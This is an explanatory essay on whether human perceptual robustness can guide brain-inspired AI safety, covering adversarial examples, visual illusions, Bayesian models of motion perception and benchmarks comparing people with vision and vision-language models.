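# How Robust Human Cognition Is, and What Its Failures Mean for Brain-Inspired AI Safety

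## The case for copying human robustness

Brain-inspired AI safety is a line of research that looks to the human brain for ways to make artificial intelligence safer. It belongs to a wider field, NeuroAI, which carries ideas between neuroscience and AI. This exchange began long before the safety research. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, descend from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the safety research, a roadmap in which fifteen researchers assess proposals ranging from fine-tuning AI on brain data to simulating entire brains. Much of their case is that people cope with unfamiliar and misleading inputs and machines often do not, so machines should borrow whatever makes the difference.

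### Terms, and one altered photograph

A system is robust if it still behaves correctly or acceptably when its inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen by an opponent. An out-of-distribution input differs markedly from the inputs that shaped the system through training or, in an animal, evolution. A blizzard is an example for a driving system trained in California. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a system err.

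The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed its pixels by amounts too small to see, and an image-recognition network then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI later identified such images as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term.

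An attack's perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change it may make. For the panda, ε was 0.007, roughly one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. This is an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately. An L2 budget limits the change over the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

It may seem odd that one step of brightness can turn a panda into a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with a weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network. Suppose the network multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction its weight favours. If the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. The change to any one pixel stays at ε however large the picture is, but n can run to a hundred thousand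 or more, and all those tiny pushes point the same way. For a whole network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the training cost J, which gives the direction in which each pixel most increases the error:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, x the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. Random noise of the same size changes the network's output very little, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out.

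### Three standards

Aimed noise and random noise have such different effects that "robust" can mean quite different things, and writers on the subject often conflate at least three of these meanings.

One measure of robustness is average accuracy under natural change. Researchers collect images with fog, blur or odd viewpoints, none of them chosen by an attacker, and count the share that a system gets right.

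Another measure is worst-case accuracy under attack. For each image, the tester searches for the most damaging change within a set limit, and the image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly. The tester usually has full access to the network's parameters. Real attackers seldom do, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains that these "white-box" tests measure vulnerability to the worst-case adversary.

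Machines still do poorly by this standard. The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images until small changes no longer alter its answer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frog and truck, the most robust network correctly labels 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% of attacked images when the attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, thirty such networks average 73.12% on untouched images and 46.69% under attack at half that limit.

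The comparable human accuracy is about 90%, but this figure calls for caution. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their own best network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and it got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team then classified those 2,629. The resulting average human accuracy of 90.46% assumes that people would get all the others right. Extrapolating from their training runs, they estimated that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match this, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

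The gap is striking, but the network and the people did not face the same test. The attack searched for weaknesses in the network, whereas the people saw images that were not designed to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the results do not show how people would do under an attack aimed at them. Some of the missing 10% is also better explained by invalid labels than by human error. In 727 of the images, by their count, the attack had blotted out the labelled object or painted in a different one, so the label no longer fitted the picture.

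The remaining standard is failing gracefully, which essentially requires a system to notice when it doesn't understand its situation. Mineault and colleagues include it in their definition of robustness, along with "knowing what you do not know". A car that slows down when it meets something strange may be safe even if it hasn't recognised what it met. A system can become more accurate and still not fail gracefully, as an early result from Goodfellow and colleagues shows. Their network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Training on attacked digits cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's confidence in its wrong answers still averaged 81.4%, which gave little sign that they were wrong.

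### Why look to the brain

Mineault and colleagues observe that humans are the only known agents capable of general intelligence. People also explore the world fairly safely, understand what others mean and cooperate, and the roadmap attributes all these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision (2018)* describes the underlying logic as an "existence proof". Before any program could recognise objects, researchers had reason to think it was possible because brains do it. Such a proof shows that something is possible, but not whether imitating the brain is the best way to achieve it.

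A person who has never seen a pink elephant recognises one at once, and a common explanation is that people represent colour, shape and texture separately and can recombine them. A network that has not learned to separate these features cannot do this. The roadmap grants that internet-scale training has helped networks handle new conditions, but argues that combinations multiply too fast for any dataset to cover them all. No dataset will hold many examples of a child running into a snowy street while an autonomous car faces a broken traffic light.

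How far this still holds depends on the domain. Zador, Fellous and colleagues make much the same case in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, an April 2026 paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, but they concede that the best language models have become "impressively robust" within language. They see the remaining brittleness in driving, robotic manipulation and industrial monitoring. They also put more weight than the roadmap on graceful failure. For example, someone who has never done any plumbing knows that they can't do it. The nervous system also works in layers, so a spinal reflex pulls the hand off a hot stove while slower circuits are still processing what happened.

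The last argument comes from evolution. Every learner needs inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that determine how it generalises beyond the examples it has seen. The roadmap treats biological perception as the result of an enormous evolutionary search for biases that work in real environments. Most AI training starts from random weights, but Zador and colleagues write that the genome encodes a compact set of rules for building a brain, and that the resulting networks contain useful structure, such as edge detectors in the visual cortex, before any task-specific learning begins.

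This argument probably supports some kinds of robustness better than others. Animals evolved among fog, dusk and half-hidden objects, so selection plausibly favored vision that copes with such natural variation. They also faced camouflaged predators and mimics, which are adversaries of a sort. But no predator could compute the most damaging change to every point of an image, so evolution gives much less reason to expect good worst-case performance against an attacker who can.

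### Robust and non-robust features

To explain why networks fail where people do not, the roadmap leans on a theory from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

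E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the most harmful permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the condition on ρ. It helps the network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause errors. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features.

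Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding training sets. They first made versions of the CIFAR-10 images that kept, as nearly as they could, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly resistant to attack, although its training set contained no attacked images. In a second experiment, they altered each image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it to match. A picture of a truck might be classified as a frog and labelled "frog", so the training set looks mislabelled to a person. Networks trained on it still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly when the new classes were random. They classified 43.7% correctly when each original class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class.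 Guessing would give 10%, and training on the true labels gives 95.3%.

So the invisible patterns carry real information, and a network that relies on them is doing what its training rewards. The patterns count as a defect only because people do not use them and expect machines not to either. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon and conclude that robust, interpretable models will need human priors built into their training. The roadmap adds that if the standard is human, human perception is a natural place to look for a solution.

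Three papers complicate this theory. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal (2026)* describes attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than non-robust features, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)* suggests that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If that is right, the features people use and the features networks use are less distinct than the theory implies.

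The roadmap also broadens the theory's definition of robustness. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness against a fixed set of small changes to an image, while Mineault and colleagues describe robust features as those that stay predictive under distribution shift, which would include snowstorms as well as attacks. Robust features may stay predictive under such shifts, but the rebuilt training sets do not establish that they do.

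### Four routes of imitation

"Copying the brain" covers several engineering programmes, and most of the roadmap's proposals fit one or more of four routes.

- Copying architecture. Engineers take a design principle from the brain, such as feedback connections or layered control, and build it into a machine that then learns from ordinary data. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI (2025)* belongs here, with its proposal to integrate actions, compositional structure and episodic memory into AI systems.
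- Fitting models to brain recordings. Researchers show an animal or a person many images, record the neural responses and train a network to predict them. The roadmap calls the result a sensory digital twin and has a technical plan for moving robustness from such twins into AI. A looser version fine-tunes an existing AI system on brain data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models (2026)* describes this use of brain data as a form of supervision.
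- Training on human behaviour. The machine learns from what people do, choose or write, and nobody needs to look inside a skull. Language models already learn this way on a vast scale, though mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.
- Simulating a whole brain. Researchers map the neurons and their connections and run the map as a program. The fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, now has a complete map. Zador and colleagues put a functional digital twin of the human brain at a twenty-year horizon.

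The routes differ in how much of human cognition they copy. Someone who copies a single design principle knows fairly well what they are copying. A model fitted to recordings or behaviour absorbs whatever regularities the data contain, including unwanted ones, and a faithful simulation would by definition reproduce everything. A few proposals, such as using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems, copy nothing from human cognition and do not depend on its robustness.

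### The argument in four premises

Put as a chain, the brain-inspired safety argument runs:

1. People are robust where current AI is not.
2. Identifiable features of human processing cause this robustness.
3. Those features can be transferred to machines.
4. The transfer does not bring equally dangerous flaws with it.

The conclusion, that copying those features would make AI safer, needs all four.

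Comparisons of people and machines provide evidence for or against premise 1. Those in vision use illusions, distorted pictures and images optimised to mislead a human viewer. Others examine experts' mistakes in their own field and framing effects, where describing the same outcomes in different words changes people's choices. A fair comparison gives people and machines the same items, and any opponent works equally hard against both. Whether the premise is true also depends on when it is assessed, because "current AI" keeps changing.

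Premise 2 is causal, which makes it harder to test. Brains differ from artificial networks in many ways, and any of them might be responsible for human robustness. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that add or remove one brain-like feature and measure the effect on robustness. *How Can Neuroscience Help Us Build More Robust Deep Neural Networks?* proposes studying networks that already contain such features. Few of these networks had been examined for robustness. Weaker evidence comes from correlations, for example if models with higher neural alignment (meaning their internal activity better predicts brain recordings) also resist attack better.

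Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robustness and human-likeness go together, which matters for premises 2 and 3. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the best of which scores 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack. For each pair of networks, they generated images that one network assigned to one class and the other to a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

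The near-chance score understates how well the networks match people. When two networks disagree and a person must side with one of them, every match for one is a miss for the other, so the four scores must average about 50%. The test can therefore show only whether some networks match people better than others, and none clearly did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network can evidently resist small perturbations without seeing categories as people do.

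The natural test of premise 3 is to build the machine and attack it in ways its developers did not train it to resist. The test should also measure accuracy on ordinary inputs, since making a system more robust can make it less accurate. Bunzel found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks score on average 8.5 percentage points lower on clean images than standard networks of the same architecture. A brain-like feature that lowered accuracy by that much would have to add enough robustness to justify the loss.

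Premise 4 concerns inherited failures, which are systematic human errors that a machine shows because its makers built or trained it to resemble people. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans have serious flaws and propose to copy selectively. Researchers can look for inherited failures by giving machines the same illusions and framing problems that mislead people. They can also measure error consistency, which is how much more often two observers err on the same items than their accuracies alone would predict. High error consistency between a machine and its human supervisor is a safety problem even when both are usually right, because the supervisor will tend to miss the machine's mistakes.

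## Visual illusions in people and in machines

Illusions are the oldest evidence that human perception fails in systematic ways. They are also a convenient test for failures that machines inherit from people, because researchers can show both the same picture. But a machine may share an illusion with people without inheriting it from them, because both may have learned from similar scenes or the machine's training text may have described the picture.

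### Four illusions and how strong they are

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, and the line whose fins flare outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back like arrowheads. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the real lengths of the lines until people could no longer tell which was longer. The arrowhead line had to be 28% longer to look equal. When blindfolded people traced raised versions with a finger, it had to be 30% longer to feel equal.

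In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a checkerboard are the same grey, but the one in a cylinder's shadow looks much lighter. In the rotating snakes illusion, patterned rings in a still picture seem to turn. Moving things also look slower when their contrast is low. In *Foggy perception slows us down*, participants matched the speeds of scenes with different visibility. When the experimenters reduced contrast evenly across the scene, 65 km/h felt like about 41 km/h.

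Knowing about an illusion does not remove it. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision works largely independently of what a person believes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman added that people can learn to distrust their impression whenever they see fins on a line. They can then act correctly despite the false perception, provided they recognise the illusion.

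Practice may make people slightly less susceptible to visual illusions. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 specialists in reading medical images with 107 students. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. Participants had to pick the larger of two circles when the surroundings suggested the opposite answer. The students were right 29% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the illusion usually outweighed the real difference in size. The specialists were right 49% of the time. They also did somewhat better on the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines distort apparent length, but no better on the Shepard's tables illusion. Neither years of experience nor the number of images read per day predicted a specialist's score, so people who are already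 less susceptible to these illusions may be drawn to the job.

### Illusions as good guesses

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, argue that many motion illusions are what a well-designed system should produce when its measurements are unreliable. Their model assumes that local measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh the measurements against this prior expectation of slow movement.

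A one-dimensional version shows how this works. Suppose that before looking, the observer expects a velocity v near 0, with a standard deviation σₚ of 10 (negative values are movement to the left). The eye then delivers a measurement m, with noise of standard deviation σₙ. If both distributions are Gaussian, the probability of v given m is proportional to

exp(−v² / 2σₚ²) · exp(−(m − v)² / 2σₙ²)

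The first factor favours slow velocities and the second favours velocities close to the measurement. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives the most probable velocity:

v* = m · σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₙ²)

If the measured speed is 10 and the noise is 2, the estimate is 10 × 100/104, or about 9.6. If the noise is 10, the estimate is 10 × 100/200, or 5. The estimate falls by about half because the observer has less reason to trust the measurement. In the full model, the effective noise is inversely proportional to contrast, so cutting contrast to a fifth raises the noise from 2 to 10.

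The equation also predicts errors in perceived direction. A thin rhombus moving sideways appears to move sideways at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move roughly sideways at both. Earlier theories needed a different rule for each case. The model has one free parameter, the ratio of the noise to the spread of expected speeds, and no value of it makes the model predict that people will be more accurate on thin rhombuses than on fat ones.

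The alternative is to report the measurement itself, which is right on average for every speed. The table below compares the two policies when the noise is 10. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| True speed | Typical error, reporting the measurement | Typical error, using the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 15.8 |

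Using the prior reduces error for speeds up to about 17, which make up about 92% of the speeds this observer will meet, but increases it for faster ones. Across all speeds, the typical error falls from 10 to 7.1. Any rule that gives one answer per measurement must be wrong about some speeds, because different true speeds can produce the same measurement. A rule that minimises average error makes its largest errors at the speeds the observer meets least often.

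Whether this bias counts as a robustness failure depends on whether the standard is average or worst-case accuracy. The bias helps make the observer accurate on average when visibility is poor, but an opponent who knows the prior can exploit it by choosing fast, faint objects. The classical illusions probably understate that weakness. Most were discovered by chance or made by hand, so they provide little evidence of how people fare against images that an algorithm has optimised to mislead them.

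The account also justifies the illusion only where the prior matches the world. Weiss and colleagues suggest that drivers may speed up in fog because low contrast makes motion look slower. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. When *Foggy perception slows us down* simulated this pattern, the illusion reversed, and 65 km/h felt like 76 in moderate fog and 94 in severe fog. The error that looks dangerous in a simplified display can therefore reverse on the road and make drivers more cautious.

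The details of the model are open to doubt. Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence that people expect slow speeds, and they adjusted the free parameter by hand for each experiment. *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2006) later inferred each person's prior from their judgements and got an accurate fit, though such a prior need not match how fast things really move. *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014) found that the low-contrast effect weakens at high speeds, which a simple preference for slowness does not predict.

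An AI system can use the same rule as people without being as biased. If an engineer builds a machine that uses this rule with a sensor whose noise is 2, it will estimate 9.6, and its illusion will be barely noticeable. The error will shrink further as the sensor improves. If the engineer instead trains the machine to reproduce the judgements of people whose noise is 10, it will learn to answer 5, however good its sensor is.

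### Does the Müller-Lyer illusion depend on culture?

The Bayesian account does not specify whether people's expectations are learned in childhood or built in by evolution. The longest-running dispute about this concerns the Müller-Lyer illusion.

In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the Müller-Lyer figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. The illusion strongly affected students in Evanston, Illinois, but hardly affected the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. The researchers proposed that people who grow up among rectangular rooms learn that outward fins usually mark a far corner and arrowheads a near one, so their vision corrects for a difference in distance that the drawing doesn't have. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues used this as a leading example of psychology's over-reliance on Western participants.

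Amir and Firestone argue that the claim is almost certainly false. Guppies, pigeons, horses and bearded dragons also fall for the illusion, although one study of dogs found no effect. The illusion persists when semicircles or bare dots replace the fins. Only hours after they could first see clearly, nine children in India who had been blind from birth with cataracts made the same mistake as sighted people on every version they saw. The original data also have problems. Segall's team excluded many participants, more than half in some groups, and including everyone moves the Zulu sample closer to the Western ones. In work from 1905, the illusion was strongest among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle.

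This is strong evidence against the idea that culture creates the illusion, but weaker evidence against the idea that surroundings change its strength, because the test with the newly sighted children recorded only which line they chose, not how large the effect was.

Perception of other figures may vary more between groups. The Coffer illusion contains both rectangles and circles, so seeing either is correct. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a direct reply to Amir and Firestone, reports rural-urban differences in several further illusions, including the café wall, where straight lines look tilted. However, Scientific American's *Why a Classic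 Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a comparison that found no strong difference between Chinese and American participants on the Ebbinghaus illusion. It also cautions that nobody has yet linked the Coffer result to the shape of people's houses.

If such differences hold up, engineers have no single "human perception" to copy. A machine trained on the judgements of American students would reproduce their perceptual habits, and its developers might well not notice.

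Amir and Firestone cite as evidence a study in which Catherine Howe and Dale Purves scanned outdoor scenes with a laser rangefinder and looked for places where the image matched the Müller-Lyer figure. Lines with outward fins tended to come from physically longer things, and this tendency was no stronger in scenes with buildings than in scenes of grass and trees. The illusion therefore matches a regularity in ordinary landscapes, so any system that learns from pictures of the world could acquire it, even if no one designed the system to copy a brain.

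### Networks that learn from natural images

*But Still It Moves* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2020) shows this happening with motion. Rideaux and Welchman trained a small network, MotionNet, to judge the speed and direction of 64,000 short clips made by sliding patches of photographs past a window. Every speed appeared equally often, so the network could not have learned that slow motion is more common. It still judged low-contrast patterns as slower, as people do, and it made the same mistake people make about the thin rhombus.

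The illusion arose because neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. A slowly moving image therefore changes little from frame to frame, while a fast one changes more, so fast clips contain more contrast overall. From these clips, MotionNet had learned to treat low contrast as a sign of low speed. When Rideaux and Welchman trained a new network on clips altered to reverse this relationship, it judged low-contrast patterns to be faster.

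From this and from tests on people, they conclude that human motion illusions also come from the link between speed and contrast, not from a belief that the world is slow. That contradicts the prior in Weiss and colleagues' model but is consistent with much of the broader idea, since in both accounts the observer relies on a real regularity and errs when a stimulus breaks it.

Because the reversal experiment changes only the images and not the network's design, it shows that the images produced MotionNet's illusion. The result in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) is harder to interpret. The study used PredNet, a network whose design follows predictive coding, a theory of the cortex in which higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones and the lower areas send back only the errors. The researchers trained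 PredNet to predict the next frame of video from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps, then fed it the rotating snakes as 20 identical frames. After enough training, its predicted frames contained rotation in the direction that people see, and almost none for similar rings that look still to people. A follow-up, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022), found that such networks could separate illusory from ordinary images in a set of 1,500.

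Watanabe and colleagues see this as evidence that predictive coding is one basis of the illusion. They may be right, but PredNet combined a brain-inspired design with hours of natural video, and either could be responsible. The illusion may also have a simpler explanation. In *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020) obtained it without prediction, from an array of standard motion detectors whose outputs level off at high values. Cats and fish also seem to see the snakes move, which suggests that the cause is fairly basic. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a network without predictive coding on the same video, and train PredNet on video with different statistics.

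If an illusion comes from the statistics of natural scenes, engineers cannot prevent it by avoiding brain-like designs, and finding it in a machine is no sign that the machine has human robustness. If it comes from a mechanism copied from the brain, engineers can leave that mechanism out, though they may lose its benefits.

### Vision-language models

Models that take in both pictures and text can also give the illusory answer because their training data include the famous figures and explanations of them. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) showed this with pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain no trick. One had Müller-Lyer fins on lines of plainly different length, and another showed an ordinary duck instead of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Of eight models, the three that best recognised real illusions (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) also treated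 most of these fakes as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the fakes as illusions.

People have no trouble seeing that a much longer line is longer, so the models' failure to do so is not one that a brain-inspired design would inherit from human vision. Ullman suggests that the models were matching the picture to similar ones from training. If so, their correct answers about real illusions may not reflect human-like vision either.

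Those models are now old, but two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that newer ones still struggle. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tested over 20 models on more than 1,000 questions about illusions and visual anomalies and reports a "fundamental divergence" from human perception. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected real-world illusions and found the models' reasoning less advanced than claimed. Overall scores like these reveal little about why a model fails. It may be fooled as a person would be, recite the textbook answer where it doesn't apply, or misread the picture in some other way.

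*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate these. Watanabe was also the first author of the PredNet study. The paper covers 25 illusions and 460,800 answers from two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. All the pictures were new. Each illusion also had a reversed version, which for figures with two sides should fool people in the opposite direction, and a control version without the misleading parts.

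Sonnet's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. It gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line is *actually* longer, but often when asked which line *looks* longer, even after being told that the lines were equal. When Sonnet could reason before answering and named a side in a two-sided figure, 85% of its choices matched the illusion people see, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. Its choices switched sides when the misleading parts were reversed, so a habit of answering "top" or "left" cannot explain them.

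This resembles the human pattern, in which people still see the illusion when they know the truth. But Watanabe points out that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data cannot rule this out. For some figures, recognising the figure was clearly enough to make the models report an illusion. The Kanizsa triangle is an illusory shape that appears between three notched discs. When the notches faced outwards, so that people would see no triangle, the models still reported one at least 90% of the time. They also described the rotating snakes as turning in the version that looks still to people. PredNet, which had no text to learn from, had not made this error.

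The near-perfect answers about physical length call for the same caution. The study checked that the models could detect a real difference of 10%, but only in control pictures without the misleading parts. In every picture with those parts, the compared lines or patches were equal, so a model that recognised the Müller-Lyer figure and replied "same" from memory would have scored perfectly without comparing the lines. These newer models still need Ullman's test, which puts the fins on lines that really differ. If they pass, they can do something that people cannot do without a ruler. If they answer "same", a human supervisor will probably catch the mistake when the difference is large, but a small difference could fool both the supervisor and the model.

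## Recognising distorted and unfamiliar images: people against machines

Bad images are a more common problem for machines than illusions, which few will ever have to judge. Lenses get wet, video signals break up, and objects end up upside down or behind something else. Early comparisons of people and machines on such images provided much of the support for premise 1, that people are robust where current AI is not. Researchers can repeat these comparisons whenever the machines improve, by showing people and models the same pictures and counting the correct answers.

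### How the human lead shrank

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had people and neural networks sort degraded photographs into 16 everyday categories, and people did far better. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version of this comparison in *LAION-C* and found that the best models matched or outperformed the best people.

In 2021, Geirhos's group published a benchmark called model-vs-human and reported "partial success" in closing the gap. Twelve of the benchmark's 17 sets of pictures use graded distortions such as noise or reduced contrast, and the other five contain sketches, silhouettes and other altered images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) puts average human accuracy on the benchmark at 72%. A 22-billion-parameter vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they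 relate) scores 80%.

The benchmark probably favours the machines, though. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to stop the brain from processing it further, and the networks had no such limit. Blur and noise were also new to networks trained on a curated set of clean photographs, but newer models learn from billions of web pictures, many of which are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A good score may therefore only mean that the distortion was in the model's training data. Li and colleagues easily found close matches for the standard test distortions in LAION-400M, a large web collection.

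### Six new distortions

They therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, and applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 categories, such as bird, boat and chair. Nineteen students took the test in a darkened booth. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Together they completed 11,400 trials, with a small bonus for high scores. The researchers also tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

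The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. The best model is not the same one in every row.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
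| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with hundreds of squares, circles and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Scatters small patches of other photographs over the picture | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a reference network would do no better than guessing.

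On checkerboards, shapes and stickers, the best models beat the best people by 18 to 41 percentage points. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model score within five points, though many models still do worse than people. Of the 18 models whose scores the paper lists, 14 do worse than the average person on mosaics and 16 do worse on glitched pictures. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people outperform every model.

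Comparing the best person with the best model slightly favours the machines. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person is chosen from about six people, while the best model is chosen from a much larger group. But this can't explain a gap of 41 points. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, averaged 54.1% over the six distortions, against 47.0% for the average person.

The machines' advantage is not clearly reassuring. The shapes and stickers hide about 62% to 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identify it from the background that remains visible. A model that detects a little water, for example, may answer "boat". Guessing from the background is sensible on average but would work poorly for a boat on a trailer, so high accuracy on these pictures may not carry over to scenes where the object is in an unusual place. The checkerboard result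 may have a less worrying explanation. Vision transformers process an image patch by patch, which could help them handle the light and dark squares independently.

Li and colleagues also trained one large model further on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures, well above the best person on both. So the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and a human lead on a particular distortion can disappear once developers train for it. The human strength worth copying would be the ability to cope with distortions that nobody prepared for.

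Training on one distortion doesn't reliably provide that ability. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained an older network on photographs overlaid with a see-through pattern of geometric shapes. It then coped with new shapes and sizes, but not new colours.

People also did better than machines in the same study. Six people sorted masked photographs into ten categories and stayed above 93% correct even under the strongest mask, while the best of five models missed about 13% of the images that people got right. This looks like the opposite of the LAION-C result on geometric shapes, where the average person scored 34.3%, but the test here favoured people. The mask was at most half opaque, the categories were easy to tell apart, and people had unlimited time. The mask was also chosen because it did the most damage to some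 of the models, and all five models were fairly small. The study is good evidence that a distortion chosen to hurt machines can barely affect people, but little evidence about which of them copes better with distortions in general.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Newer models that combine vision and language have some surprising weak points. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, under 133 distortion settings. On ordinary questions about undistorted pictures, the nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% right. Most mild distortions lowered accuracy by a point or less. Mild glass blur, which is like looking through slightly textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while a drastic change in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. The worst settings, which resampled or warped the picture, lowered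 it by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at full strength.

Saxena and colleagues call these models "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The models tolerate changes in colour and brightness, but slightly shifting parts of a picture can cause errors. An engineer may well think such a distorted image harmless, so these failures are hard to predict by eye. The results show that a high average can hide a few serious weaknesses, and larger models did not reliably avoid them. The largest Qwen model had a bigger worst-case drop than the smallest (29.4 points against 26.3). The results don't show that people would do better on every one of these pictures.

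A machine that can't recognise an object might still fail gracefully if it can tell that its picture is bad. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested a similar ability by asking 18 vision-language models to choose, from four options, which distortion a picture had and how severe it was. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 pictures, and their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time. With so small a sample, the vote's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 72%, so people and the best model are about level.

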